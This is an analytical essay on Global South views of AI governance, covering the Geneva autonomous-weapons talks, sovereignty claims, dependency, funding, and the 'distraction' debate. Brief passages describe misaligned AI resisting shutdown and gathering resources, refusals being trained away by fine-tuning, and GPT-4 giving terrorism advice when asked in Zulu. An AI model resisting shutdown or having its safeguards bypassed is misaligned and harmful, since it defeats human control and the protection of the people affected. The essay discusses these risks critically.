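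The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Brazil, Mexico and Panama led the push to finish one within a year, together with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Pakistan said the decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

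But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block the rest. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the final night. Under an early version, states would negotiate a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. By about two in the morning, they would instead negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument.

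A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted binding rules, including Brazil, gave way in the last hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this account and adds that a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The rules they propose may be binding or optional. India had argued in 2023 that the CCW was the right forum for the subject, and by the end of 2026 the talks there had led to an agreement to continue them.

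Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue one elsewhere. Governments that could not get what they wanted from the CCW have done this before, negotiating separate treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But such a treaty binds only the states that join. Two European diplomats told Politico that Turkey was among the countries resisting binding rules in Geneva. Even if Sierra Leone and Brazil accepted every restriction they have asked for, Turkish companies could keep selling drones to any African government that stayed outside the treaty.

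## The case for extending sovereignty claims to human control over AI

A government that calls for human control over weapons it will never build already accepts that people have a claim over machines that others control. A small group of writers, many of them connected with African research programmes, makes a similar claim about advanced AI in general. They argue that dependence on foreign firms makes the danger of losing control over AI worse, because the people who would suffer have so little influence over the people taking the risk. They therefore do not see warnings about this danger as a distraction from the problem of dependence.

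No single text sets out the whole argument, but together these writers supply the parts:

1. People in most countries are exposed, or soon will be, to powerful AI systems that firms in a few other countries build.
2. They have almost no say in whether or how those firms build them.
3. The systems may escape their makers' control, and the damage would not stop at the makers' borders.
4. A people with a right to govern itself has a right to a say in decisions that could kill its members or permanently end its power to govern.
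5. Self-determination therefore requires a say over whether and how anyone builds such systems.

The argument goes beyond ordinary complaints about foreign suppliers because an AI system might escape its developer's control. If a firm could always control its system, a health ministry could protect itself with a good contract, including a local off switch and heavy penalties. But a supplier can't guarantee control it doesn't have, and a contract doesn't protect a neighbouring country that never bought the system but is harmed by it. Countries therefore need a say earlier, when firms decide what to train.

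The claim about rights is easier to dispute. States routinely impose risks on foreigners. France, for example, runs a nuclear power station at Cattenom, close to Luxembourg, whose government has long wanted it shut. If sovereignty means deciding what happens on one's own territory, it arguably protects America's right to train models as much as Kenya's right to refuse them. The usual answer is that sovereignty never included a right to damage the neighbours. But "a say" could mean anything from a consultation to a veto, and a veto for every government would be very hard to defend. The premises seem to support something in between, such as a right to information about dangerous projects and a vote on the rules for them.

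Nothing in the list mentions colonialism, and a Belgian could endorse it. Colonial history helps explain why some countries are less able to refuse a risk or recover from a disaster, but the basic complaint applies to nearly everyone outside the United States and China.

### Six risks in one paper

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) state the concern most fully in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six ways such systems could make existing weaknesses in the South much worse.

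Much like Singh and Vale, they worry that AI will let companies bring offshored work home, but they expect factory jobs to follow call-centre jobs once robots improve. Autonomous weapons also risk making war cheaper for whoever starts it. Rebels and poor states might not be able to build such weapons, but they could get them from foreign backers or smugglers, or wait for the price to fall. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017.

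AI could also entrench dictatorships. A government could use AI agents to follow its critics indefinitely, and an autocrat might prefer machines to soldiers because machines don't disobey out of conscience. Abungu and colleagues add the condition "if controllable", which is important because a system that has escaped everyone's control is no use to a dictator. Entrenched dictatorship and loss of control are therefore partly alternative dangers.

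The argument that people in the South are unusually exposed to manipulation is the weakest of the six. Surveys do find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do. But the paper also argues that people with less schooling are more gullible, citing research on scientific misinformation and a literacy figure from the website of a safari company's foundation. That argument comes close to the stereotype that Radiya-Dixit and Christin's interviewees complained about, that people in the South do not understand technology.

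The argument about culture is much better. Language models learn from internet text, which over-represents the West, and their answers on psychological tests most resemble those of people in rich Western democracies. Developers then adjust the models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In a related method, another AI system judges the answers by principles that people wrote. Either way, the judges' values get into the model. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, GPT-3, and attributed the change to human feedback. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt such systems, people in the Global South may have to live with foreign assumptions in their schools and offices.

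They anticipate the reply that AI could help save endangered languages, and answer that a culture can survive and still be subordinate. A language model that speaks perfect Yoruba but gives the advice about marriage that a Californian would give would fit their description.

The sixth risk is misalignment. A capable system with the wrong goal may resist shutdown and gather resources to achieve it. Abungu and colleagues think this could cause mass death, possibly human extinction. Human feedback can contribute to this risk too, because evaluators sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake.

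The paper raises two concerns about the same training method. If the method works, the system absorbs its judges' culture, and if it fails, the system may pursue goals that nobody chose. A firm that solved misalignment to its own satisfaction could still sell Mexico a health service with no place for the midwife's knowledge, which is a good reason to hold both concerns.

Abungu and colleagues add that mass deaths are bad anywhere but "particularly unjust" in the South when the technology responsible was developed in the North and mainly benefits it. Their complaint is that some people would bear a risk for other people's gain, which need not imply that a death in Nairobi is worse than a death in Ohio. The complaint depends on who benefits, and that could change. If cheap AI doctors saved a million African lives, the South would be getting something in return for the risk, though its people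 could still object that nobody had asked them. The sovereignty argument depends on this objection about consent, which Abungu and colleagues do not quite make in their sentence about benefits.

They also say that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions. This gives people in the Global South a reason to value future lives that does not depend on Nick Bostrom's arguments, although the paper's only example is a 1955 work on southern Africa.

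Abungu and colleagues doubt that national rules alone would help, because users can get round a ban with a virtual private network, and the data centres may be abroad. They recommend expert study groups and coalitions of states that press AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still being developed.

### What poorer countries could do to the firms

People can press for something without being able to make anyone listen. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) identified four firmer forms of influence: data centres, human feedback work, the fine-tuning of open models, and international rule-making. Its main examples are India and Singapore, although the 2024 paper excludes Singapore from the Global South.

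A country that hosts the computers for a large training run could inspect them. AIRAWAT, an Indian government supercomputer, ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India. The 2023 paper suggests that host countries require developers to report large training runs and to pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. Private operators would also have to check who their customers were. But the paper also says that Southern governments are "a lot more desperate" for investment, so it is hard to imagine them imposing heavy penalties on investors.

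This influence is mostly potential in 2026. The 10-megawatt sites that the paper treated as large enough are tiny compared with those leading firms now use, and the United States and China have most of the world's capacity. Kenya has shown that a government can refuse a data centre, but it acted to protect its electricity supply. India is offering a 20-year tax holiday to attract the industry that it would have to police under this proposal.

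Human feedback gives poorer countries a different kind of leverage, because many of the people who provide it live there. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of data work in four countries, concludes that Venezuela, Brazil and Madagascar shape even AI based in the United States. Abungu, Malonza and Adan want governments to raise the minimum wage for labellers and tax the companies that employ them. Aligning a model would then cost more, which would slow the development of highly capable AI.

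Higher wages would be welcome for their own sake, but the safety argument for them is weak. It depends on firms refusing to release a badly misaligned model, so that they must either pay for feedback or stop. A careless firm could buy less feedback. It could also move the work to another country, or pay the higher wages, as the paper admits. This source of influence has probably weakened the most since 2023, as developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, and use AI systems as judges. It is hard to be sure, because firms rarely say who does their remaining human feedback. The workers themselves have never had much influence, because the client writes the instructions. A Kenyan who rates answers by a Californian rulebook helps to spread Californian values, which would explain how models can be so Western when much of the labour is not.

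Fine-tuning means giving an existing model a little more training to change what it does. By 2023, new techniques had cut the memory needed to fine-tune a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which a single powerful chip can provide. A developer in Bengaluru could therefore turn a safe open-weight model into a dangerous one. The paper proposes that such developers assess the risks, report them to a government agency and, in serious cases, get approval before release.

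This claim has held up best. In 2023 it depended largely on Meta's willingness to keep releasing models, but Chinese firms now supply powerful ones too. The claim also casts doubt on the 2024 paper's view that fine-tuning on local data could hardly change a model's basic values. If a small team can train away a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, it can presumably change the model's views on family life too.

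ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* goes further and proposes ending open access to frontier models. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, worries that an open system may soon improve itself "with no way to switch it off", whereas the owner of a proprietary model has a kill switch. The article misleadingly cites OpenAI as an example of openness, although the company's best models are proprietary. It also asks whether such decisions can stay in private hands. The question is warranted because the article's proposal would leave the kill switch with a foreign company.

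The fourth source of influence is diplomacy. Abungu, Malonza and Adan point out that Southern states have repeatedly changed international rules. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, India insisted that rich countries cut their emissions first, and the final text says they should take the lead. In 2001, African states and their allies obtained a declaration from the World Trade Organization that public health could justify overriding drug patents, which made it easier to get cheap HIV medicines.

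These are real victories, but in both cases the South mainly won looser obligations for itself. Control over AI would require it to restrain the most powerful companies and states in the world. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer but less encouraging precedent. The paper credits non-aligned states with making the treaty's reviews fairer, yet the nuclear powers still have their weapons. It also praises the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, for securing decisions by consensus at the UN's trade and development conference, but Russia used the same principle to hold up the weapons talks in Geneva.

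Abungu, Malonza and Adan also warn that Southern governments might use their diplomatic weight to demand weaker rules if they come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to development. Judging by the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated, many governments are already fairly close to believing this.

Diplomacy is still an option in 2026, and there are more forums for it. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports a session at which Eileen Donahoe, a former American ambassador, asked how countries that don't control the origins of frontier AI can still act on its safety. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* calls for stronger implementation of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which aim to expand testing in Southern contexts. It also calls for procedures to withdraw AI tools that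 fail to respect rights. These procedures would let people stop a system already in use, but only if it still responds to human commands.

### Regional expertise and the fear of coups

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that sovereignty starts with expertise, because a government can't negotiate over risks that its officials don't understand. Their recommendations are for the Africa AI Council, which was initiated by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, and endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. They want the Council to quickly convene a working group of African experts to agree a common position and represent the continent abroad. They then want it to set up a permanent regional task force to test models and advise governments, because separate national institutions would take most countries too long.

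They mention human extinction among the possible harms, but their evidence concerns faults that models already show in African languages. GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu, and language models tend to make more false claims in African languages than in English. An American test team might miss both faults. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* argues more generally that a country that can't test imported systems depends on other people's evidence about them. A later commentary by Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, presents spending on AI safety and security as a help to development, which may persuade finance ministers more easily than the risk of extinction does.

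Testing gives a country knowledge it can use as a reason to refuse a product, but no power over what a firm trains in Texas. The task force would therefore give African governments much less say than self-determination is supposed to require, though they could actually set it up.

Another argument for acting early is that AI-enabled coups might come first in developing countries. Safeguards usually reflect the laws and politics of a firm's home country, so a model that refuses to help overthrow the American government might be less likely to refuse when the target is a government elsewhere. A foreign power could also support a small local group in return for minerals or military bases. There are precedents without AI. The United Fruit Company's interests helped bring about the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians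 had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents, which Huawei denied.

These cases show that foreign companies can help people take or keep power, but not that AI coups would start in the South. Plotters in Mali and Niger have taken power with ordinary soldiers. AI would matter more after a coup, if the new ruler no longer needed the soldiers' loyalty. The armies closest to replacing soldiers with machines mostly belong to richer states. A coup of this kind also requires AI that obeys the plotters, so the risk of one strengthens the case for giving people a say over foreign technology but doesn't make that technology more likely to escape human control.

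### Gradual disempowerment and dependency theory

People might also lose control without any AI system escaping or anyone plotting. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human work and thought. States educate their citizens because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms pay wages that people then spend on things they want.

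If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, as when companies use their new wealth to influence the law. People as a whole could lose their influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They could still be rich but decide very little, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, or they could become unable to afford land, energy or food, which it calls absolute disempowerment.

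This argument resembles dependency theory, which Latin American economists and sociologists did much to develop in the mid-twentieth century. The theory holds that poor countries are poor because of how they joined a world economy that serves a wealthy core, not simply because they are at an earlier stage than rich ones. Mohamed and colleagues explain that it traces today's imbalances to relations between colonial capitals and their peripheries, though they warn that such pairs can oversimplify people's lives. In both accounts, a country can keep its flag and its elections while the decisions that matter are made elsewhere, and each round of dependence makes the next harder to avoid.

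But dependency theory describes a core that needs the periphery's labour, minerals and markets, which gives the periphery something to withhold. Workers can strike, and oil producers can form a cartel. In gradual disempowerment the system stops needing people, so a strike by data labellers would achieve nothing. Minerals might keep their value, but that might not protect citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states to show how governments become less responsive when their money doesn't come from taxpayers, and several of those states are in Africa and the Middle East.

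A poor country could reach this position before a rich one. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* explains that workers in low-paid export jobs have learned skills that they later took to other firms or used to start their own. If AI takes over those jobs, a country loses the training as well as the wages. The United States could at least tax its AI companies and redistribute the money, whereas Bangladesh would have to ask for a share.

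Colonial history also suggests an objection to the first step of the theory. King Leopold's Congo depended completely on Congolese labour and treated the labourers atrociously. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past systems did terrible things, but answer that reliance on people still limited the harm, because a system that neglected basic human needs would eventually collapse. But a plantation owner who could buy more slaves could neglect those needs for a long time before facing collapse.

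Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. This passes over the killing and dispossession that came first. The comparison may be better than they realise, because settlers mostly wanted land and could do without Indigenous labour. Kulveit and colleagues fear that everyone could end up in roughly the same position, living on land that an expanding economy needs when it doesn't need them.

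This argument assumes that the process continues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. Politics could interrupt that progress, as voters and courts have interrupted many profitable activities before.

### Conquistadors, and who uses the word

Latin American and South Asian writers seem to connect colonialism with losing control over AI much more rarely than African writers. The clearest Latin American example is *The Silicon Conquistadors*, in which Lobo, a lawyer and ethicist, imagines AI approaching humanity as European ships once approached the Aztecs and the Māori. He warns that even a benevolent AI might resemble the boarding schools that tried to eliminate Indigenous cultures in Canada and Australia. He writes that Latin Americans learned about unwanted maternal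 care "when we rebelled against 'Mother Spain'".

Lobo proposes a second Valladolid debate. Around 1550 the Spanish king ordered a pause in conquest while scholars considered whether it was just, and Lobo thinks humanity should pause to consider AI in the same way. The debate is an awkward model for anyone who cares about consent, because Spaniards held it without the people of the Americas. Lobo says that humans today, unlike those peoples, have the power to pause, but the people who have it are mainly in California, Washington and Beijing.

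A comparable South Asian text is even harder to find. India matters a great deal in the 2023 paper because of its supercomputers and diplomatic weight, but the paper is by researchers from an African programme. Indian scholars may well have made the connection in less widely known work.

Lobo uses colonial language throughout, and Segun and colleagues write of "data-colonial dependency". Most of the others share these concerns but don't use colonial language. The 2024 paper draws on decolonial studies in its account of culture and uses the word "subordination", but it doesn't call AI companies colonisers. Wiaterek and colleagues write about sovereignty and reliance on foreign expertise, and ISS African Futures writes about private power. These texts are good evidence that someone can worry about both foreign domination and losing control of AI.

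### Whether the agenda is imported

A critic could reply that this is a foreign agenda presented under African names. *Dependency, Data and Decolonisation* (Reddyhoff, 2022) describes how this might happen, since researchers outside Western universities depend on those inside for money, and ideas, education and technology come with it. If all the available grants are for one kind of question, funders can steer research toward it without giving orders.

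The authors' affiliations give the critic some support. When the 2024 paper appeared, Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Iradukunda was at Harvard. Of their three co-authors, one worked at the Canadian think tank that published the paper, one worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and one was an undergraduate at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The think tank's supporters include the Canadian government. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a $2.8 million grant to GovAI on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI catastrophe. The grant came after the paper, so it shows one author's professional circles, not who paid for the research.

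The ILINA Program, a Nairobi-based research group that Abungu coordinates, is a more direct case. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a funding appeal on Manifund, asks for money to pay each fellow $12,000 so that talented Africans can learn about existential risk from AI and perhaps work on it. ILINA's list of research interests invites projects that guide African policymakers in ways "aligned with AI safety objectives". The programme is recruiting people to a cause, as many research programmes do. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo also name ILINA among the hubs the Africa AI Council should build on, so Abungu was recommending an organisation he runs.

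Foreign money supports other approaches too. iAfrica reports that the University of Cape Town will host an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace under a British and Canadian programme. Even the effort to question Western definitions of safety began in Washington, where Okolo (2025) launched it at Brookings in *A new writing series*. Most lead authors in the literature on digital colonialism also work at Northern institutions. Rejecting arguments because of foreign funding would therefore rule out almost all of them on both sides.

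African researchers changed the agenda to a large extent when they took it up, which is a better test of their independence. Five of the six risks in the 2024 paper are not about misalignment, and cultural subordination seldom features in Northern writing about catastrophe. The 2023 paper also criticises its own field, with a footnote objecting to Open Philanthropy's preference for hiring specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy, which an obedient grantee would probably have left out.

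The 2023 paper is more open to criticism for the basic assumptions it borrows. It assumes that AI catastrophe is plausible, citing Bostrom and the American philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and treats Southern countries mainly as places where someone else's safety plan could fail. Its proposal to tax data labelling takes this approach further. Because poor countries would lose jobs under the tax, Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest that aid and loan conditions could persuade governments to adopt it. African governments have had decades of experience with such conditions. A finance minister who taxed the employers of Kenyan workers because a lender in Washington required it would have trouble calling that self-determination.

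## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harm

Singh and Vale, among other critics, say that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can test it whatever one thinks of the critics' politics. A 2023 essay in Noema listed regulators, the public and other AI researchers as the people who might be distracted. Survey experiments can test the effect on the public. Grants and published papers show where money and research effort go, and summit declarations show what governments put on their agendas.

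### What frightening headlines did to American and British readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey site Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

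One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms to society or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

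| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
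| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the critics are right, the numbers for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, which just misses significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely among Americans. A small effect in Britain is still possible, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were.

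People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make Americans forget about bias or job losses.

It is weaker evidence about priorities, because a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten but have time to campaign against only one. The earlier surveys also asked people to rank the risks and sign a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense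 of present ones.

### Why the result may not hold in Kenya, Brazil or India

Nobody in Kenya, Brazil or India took part, and people there may start from different opinions. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) lists existential risk among Western worries, alongside jobs, privacy and bias. For Kenya it describes hopes for farming, finance and city planning, and fears of surveillance and too much government control. For Brazil it mentions privacy. A reader in Nairobi who has never worried about biased algorithms has less concern about present harms to displace. The same headlines might also give that reader a first reason to distrust AI, in which case concern about every kind of harm could rise. The American results don't show which is more likely.

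The surveys also leave out some relevant harms. Hoes and Gilardi's immediate risks include bias, misinformation and job losses, which also worry people in Kenya, but the literature on digital colonialism is at least as concerned with data labellers' wages, land and water, and dependence on foreign suppliers. If a nurse in Kisumu read about killer machines and stayed just as worried about misinformation, but lost interest in who owns the clinic's servers, the experiment would record no distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection, that neither visions of utopia and dystopia nor a focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to the Global South.

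The critics are also often talking about donors, editors and ministers. A minister with only one official to spare has to choose whether that person works on present harm or on catastrophe, which a survey respondent doesn't have to do.

### Grants and research papers

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence of this displacement after a year in which fear of human extinction from AI had become front-page news. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he examined new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism. He concluded that attention to extinction risk had probably not distracted from present harms so far.

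Grunewald's search data go back to January 2022. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical swing) in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald names copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion, but his table also shows a small fall for "AI ethics", with an interval that excludes zero. Neither result means much, because the method relies on the assumption, which he admits is false, that nothing else drove several kinds of search at once.

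The grants are better evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also renewed its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, at a higher annual rate. But Grunewald acknowledges that foundations can take many months to change course, and all the recipients he lists are American organisations. He also discloses that he is closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. This doesn't make his figures wrong, but a critic might have looked for a research group in Nairobi or Bengaluru that had lost its funding.

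Both kinds of funding have grown since then. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years on areas including work, democracy and education, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes its aim as reducing rich developers' control over the technology, which is close to what critics of digital colonialism want. Humanity AI has since announced its first grants, totaling $18 million.

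Money for preventing catastrophe is harder to add up. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects estimates for each funder but says that many are best guesses and that some grants may appear twice. An earlier version reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave around $1 billion to all its causes that year, but the bulletin has no total for its unpublished AI safety grants. Together, these funders therefore probably give more than Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year, though other foundations also fund work on present harms.

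If both budgets are growing, fear of catastrophe has not simply taken money from work on present harms. But Grunewald mentions that the money for AI safety could come from areas unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving funds global health as well as AI safety. If concern about AI ever led it to spend less on malaria, people in the Global South would lose a great deal, even if no AI ethics group lost a grant.

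The critics' best evidence comes from what AI researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and studied bias less, until only academics gave it much attention. Adjusted for shared authorship, the number of papers on misinformation was eight for the companies and 53 for the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with misinformation, medicine, finance or other high-stakes uses and risks.

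Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, but their data can't separate the two. A company that sells a chatbot has good reason not to publish research on how it misleads patients, even if nobody there has thought about extinction. Ethics kept a fairly steady share of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted, which suggests that the decline is mainly inside companies. The 4% figure should also be compared with the universities' figure, which was only 6%. Both come from searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so they would miss relevant papers that use different vocabulary.

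### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The global AI summits provide something like a natural experiment, because catastrophe went from being their main subject to being absent from their declaration in just over two years. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments including those of Brazil, India and Kenya said it was also urgent to deal with present harms. But they gave those harms a paragraph and set a work programme for frontier risk alone, which is much the kind of displacement critics describe.

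The Paris summit of February 2025 reversed the emphasis of the earlier summits. Its statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), covers digital divides, working conditions, market concentration and energy, and mentions safety mostly in praising those summits. We would expect this shift if fear of catastrophe had been keeping present harms off the agenda and then receded.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 doesn't fit that explanation. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains nothing about losing control of AI or human control of weapons, and nothing about bias, discrimination, privacy or human rights. It is about access, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth, and every initiative it mentions is voluntary. The final version also dropped a term favoured by each side of the distraction debate. The consultancy DGA Group points out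 in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* that it omitted "inclusivity" and renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons".

Adoption and investment took the place of concern about both catastrophe and present harm. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. In New Delhi, civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day technology company chiefs attended. A panel that included Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Rachel Adams, who was also there, told Devex (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*) that she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down. She asked whose view of its pace people were listening to, a question that someone who feared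 losing control of AI could also ask.

Declarations are only one measure of an agenda, and changes of host and American president could explain much of the shift. Bletchley and Seoul also led governments to set up AI safety institutes with staff and budgets, whereas New Delhi produced no new coalition of middle powers, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). The South African think tank complains that global safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The institutes may still deserve this criticism, although the summit declarations no longer do.

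Talk of catastrophe is even less likely to be keeping African governments from discussing dependence, because frontier AI seldom comes up in the strategies and statements that Iluobe and Selvan read.

### What the philosophers answer

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

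1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
3. AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders aim legislation at future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would distract people from present harms.

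Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear. Against the fourth effect, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also doubt that attention is zero-sum, though they accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might not help prevent a takeover. They judge the argument largely unsupported.

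That seems right for American policy, but their version of the argument is easier to refute than the critics' own. Their version requires all four effects to occur, so disproving one refutes the first premise, whereas a critic needs only one effect to occur and distract from present harm. Their evidence that attention isn't zero-sum comes largely from Grunewald, so the two analyses are not independent. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

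The complaint about who sets the agenda is closest to the second effect. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, and that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk. They may well be right about the cause, but a critic such as Ahmed, who objects to Western experts exporting their own rules, can accept all of this without dropping the objection. People in Accra are no better represented if executives would dominate AI policy whatever the topic, and the signatories' professions don't show which countries had a say.

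They also follow Grunewald in defending Bletchley's priorities, arguing that international summits naturally deal with global problems and leave local ones to national governments. This argument works for Britain, which can regulate the firms that operate there and has leverage over them. It works less well for Kenya, where a biased lending model may come from a foreign company that the country's regulators have little power over. Such a country might need an international forum for the harms that Bletchley left to national governments.

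### Studies that would decide the question

Testing the part of the claim about the public requires repeating the experiment in Kenya, Brazil and India, in Swahili, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English, with participants who don't take surveys regularly. The list of harms should include data labelling, water use and dependence on foreign firms. Participants should also have to make a trade-off, for example by dividing a real donation between a group that tests frontier models and one that represents content moderators. Some should read the warning from a Californian executive and others from a Kenyan scientist, because critics object to who gives the warning as much as to what it says.

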